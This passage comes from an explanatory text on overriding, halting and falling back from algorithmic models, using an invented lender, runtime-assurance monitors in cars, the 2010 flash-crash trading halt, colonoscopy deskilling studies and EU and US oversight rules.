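The people who notice a problem often lack the power to stop the model. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns to make organisations give up harmful algorithms. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, some within hours and others after years. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care provided through Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. One recipient asked the state to turn it off and go back to assessments by people. Officials resisted, and the state gave up the algorithm only three years later, after a court had invalidated it. The campaigns were about harm in general, not sudden shifts, but a shift would do most of its damage long before such a campaign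 succeeded.

The person with authority should also not gain from a bad decision. In its *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve (2011) wrote that effective challenge to a model depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". The Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks to identify who approves overrides and to track the results of overrides separately. The Central Bank of the UAE requires risk managers to review a business line's overrides before they take effect, and it forbids banks from ignoring an approved model because its results are commercially unwelcome. A rule like that might have given Zillow a second opinion before it made offers to meet its purchasing target.

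Reviewing an override before it takes effect takes time, and the model may be doing damage in the meantime. One compromise is to let a senior underwriter stop lending for three days while a committee investigates. If the underwriter is wrong, the lender loses about 48, a tenth of its monthly profit. Decisions that commit money the company can't get back, such as raising its offers for houses, could still need approval first.

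### A fallback, and the capacity to run it

A fallback must not fail for the same reason as the model. If the lender returned to last year's model after the layoffs, that model would also predict a risk of about 4% for salaried applicants, because it learned from the same good years.

Review by people would be a poor fallback for this lender. Even with perfect underwriters, reviewing every salaried applicant after the layoffs would earn it only 14 per 100 applicants. Each defaulter the underwriters miss costs 9, so two misses would turn the profit into a loss of 4. Refusing everyone loses nothing, so review would be better only if the underwriters caught at least 13 of the 14 defaulters.

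If people are the right fallback, a manager has to work out how many are needed. If each review takes 45 minutes, reviewing 800 applications a month takes 600 hours, or four full-time underwriters working 150 hours each. In ordinary months the model refers no applications to them, so their jobs are easy to cut. A lender that keeps only one underwriter can review 200 applications a month and must decide in advance what to do with the other 600. Postponing those would be safer than having one person skim all 800.

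### Switching back

An override can prevent people from learning whether it is still needed. A lender that refuses all salaried applicants, for example, gets no new repayment records from them. It could approve 20 of them a month at random, as it could with the self-employed, which would cost 8 a month at the post-layoff default rate. If the default rate then returned to 4%, the lender would need about 54 loan outcomes, on average, before its records were 20 times as probable under a 4% rate as under a 14% rate. Making that many test loans would take nearly three months, and the lender would have to wait a year to learn the outcome of each one.

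The lender can also keep the old model running in the background without using its predictions to make decisions. The OCC (2011), a US bank regulator, advised that when banks adjust a model, they test both the original and adjusted versions against actual outcomes. It said that if the adjusted version did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the original. A bank can use the same comparison to decide when to drop an overlay.

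Restarting should require stronger evidence than a return to just below the level that led to the stop. If the lender stopped whenever it estimated the salaried default rate at over 10% and restarted whenever the estimate fell below 10%, an estimate that moved between 9.5% and 10.5% would switch lending on and off every few weeks. Restarting only below 8% would prevent this. An override can also be set to lapse on a fixed date unless a named manager renews it and gives reasons. Such a rule might have ended some of the bank overlays that outlasted the pandemic.

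### Passing control to a simpler controller

A car or an aircraft may have less than a second to respond, so engineers sometimes automate the override. In *runtime assurance*, a complex controller, which may be a learned model, operates the machine while a *monitor* checks that it is safe for that controller to continue. If a check fails, the monitor passes control to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers have verified under stated assumptions. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It is attractive because engineers don't have to verify the complex controller.

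In a self-driving car, the simple controller might do nothing except brake. The monitor must pass control to it while braking can still prevent a collision. A car travelling at speed v, which takes a time τ to start braking and then slows at a rate a, stops within a distance of

vτ + v²/(2a).

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The monitor therefore has to act before the gap to a stationary obstacle falls to 50 metres, however confident the learned controller is. This check requires only the speed and the distance, not an evaluation of the controller's plan.

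A shift can also invalidate the monitor's assumptions. On ice, the car might decelerate at only 1 m/s² and need 210 metres to stop, so a monitor that still assumed a stopping distance of 50 metres would act far too late. If the monitor gets its distance to the obstacle from a learned vision system, and that system fails to detect the obstacle, the monitor won't act at all. Braking to a stop may also be the wrong fallback, as it was for cars that blocked junctions in San Francisco.

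The monitor must therefore detect when the car has left its *operational design domain*, the conditions for which engineers designed it and made their safety claims. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in too few training pictures. The detector may also fail to learn another European sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A monitor that checked only whether the car was in Europe would miss both problems with European signs. Hodge and colleagues add that developers need a plan for each alert, covering the immediate action, an assessment of its impact and the steps to fix the cause.

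A lender also has a kind of stopping distance. With an alarm based on repayments, it would make about 9,700 loans after the layoffs before the alarm went off. Those loans would cost it about 3,900, or eight months of ordinary profit. The automatic stop protects the lender only if it can survive that loss. If it can't, it has to lend less in ordinary times.

### The five-second halt of 6 May 2010

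Exchanges also use automatic overrides. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered the same afternoon. One firm was selling E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the firm's program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought at first, then sold heavily and began trading contracts back and forth among themselves.

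This trading raised the volume without bringing in buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the program sold faster as volume rose. To use invented numbers, if volume went from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program would sell 4,500 a minute instead of 900.

The program had sold about 35,000 of its intended 75,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., according to the regulators' report, which Mother Jones (2010) quotes. At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Selling pressure eased, more buyers came forward, and prices stabilised once trading resumed.

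The halt met all five requirements. The trigger was the risk of a cascade of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. The exchange had given its software the authority to stop trading. As a fallback, the market collected orders without executing them. This required no extra staff, and trading restarted after a fixed time.

CME Group, which owns the exchange and had an interest in defending its system, pointed out that share prices kept falling after the futures had stopped. Shares had no such mechanism. This comparison is stronger evidence than the timing alone, because anything that happens at the bottom of a fall can seem to have ended it. But traders were buying in one market while selling in the other, so the share market was not an independent control. Conditions also did not return to normal at once. FIA, a futures industry association, reports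 that the gap between buying and selling prices soon narrowed but that far fewer orders than before were waiting to be filled.

A pause helps only if something useful can arrive before it ends. In the 2010 Flash Crash, a five-second pause was long enough for new orders to arrive. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. Traders would then need time to work out what the news meant for prices. For the lender, even a five-week pause would not show whether its newest borrowers would repay.

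The case is only indirect evidence about learned models, because the selling program followed a fixed rule and the high-frequency traders' programs may not have been fitted to data.

### Whether people can still do the work

A fallback that depends on people will fail if they have lost the skill to work without the model. This loss can be tested for in colonoscopy, where some hospitals now use software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without it in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

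The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

As the review notes, the study did not assign the before and after periods at random, so the season, a longer trend or a change in patients could explain some of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance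 tends to produce the same pattern, because an unusually good three months is usually followed by a more ordinary three.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means doctors found growths less often after exposure to the software.

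| Study and group | Before the software | Without it, after exposure | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors extends down to 0.76, which is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The software had not improved these doctors' detection rate while they used it, so they may never have come to rely on it. They also got practice from the 1,045 colonoscopies they performed after its removal. The average over that period could hide a poor first week, which may be the week that matters in an emergency.

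The software may even help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with it went on to perform higher-quality colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

Regular practice is a sensible precaution even while the size of the effect is uncertain. The lender could have its underwriters decide 40 applications a month without seeing the model's prediction, at a cost of about 29 in reviews. The lender would also learn how good its underwriters are. But they would only be practicing on ordinary applicants, so they would need simulated cases to prepare for a shock.

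### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and bring the system to a safe stop. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act classes most assessments of people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so these rules would cover the invented lender's model if it were used in the EU.

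The duties were due to apply to uses such as credit scoring from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 14 is fairly detailed about the power to stop a system, but it sets no minimum staffing level and no test for restarting it. Its provision on automation bias may also achieve little, since training and instructions have not reliably prevented that bias in experiments.

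EU rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, are narrower and more concrete. A trading firm must have a *kill function* that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, and its monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Compliance staff must always have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. These rules cover the trigger and the authority well, but cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. The hedge funds that lost money in August 2007 already held their positions, so a kill function would not have protected them from further losses on those positions.

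American regulators loosened their guidance on bank models on 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 version. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and AI, except generative and agentic systems, so it applies to a learned credit model. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

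The old guidance advised banks to examine why staff overrode a model and to track the results. If staff overrode a model often, or if their overrides consistently improved its performance, the model probably needed revision. The new guidance mentions overlays as one response to a model that no longer performs as expected, but does not discuss overrides. Banks still have good reason to keep the old practice, because without records of overrides and their results they can't tell whether an underwriter is showing good judgement or just nervousness. More guidance may follow, since the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces that the regulators plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

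### Whether oversight duties correct anything

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Such a requirement may still make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, because the agency can answer critics by pointing to the person overseeing it and leave the algorithm unchanged. That person may also be blamed for a failure they had little chance of preventing.

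Clinicians followed deliberately biased models, which supports Green's view of what people can do. The hotline workers in Allegheny County are a partial counterexample, because they followed wrong scores less often than right ones.

Lawmakers could respond to Green by tying the duty to tested performance, and his own proposal is similar. It would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review the agency's case before adoption. A regulator could, for example, require an organisation to plant faulty predictions among real ones and count how many its reviewers catch. To be 90% confident that reviewers catch at least 80% of such faults, the regulator would need 11 planted faults if the reviewers caught every one (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09), or 18 if they missed one.

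Such a test covers only failures that someone has thought of. Testers can easily plant a file in which a broken data feed has replaced the true values with zeros, but mass layoffs are harder to imitate because every file would look normal and the evidence would be in the news. Reviewers who know that a test is under way may also pay more attention than usual. If reviewers fail the test, the organisation has to withdraw the model or restrict it to cases where mistakes do little harm. If it carries on as before, the test only adds to the false reassurance that Green describes.
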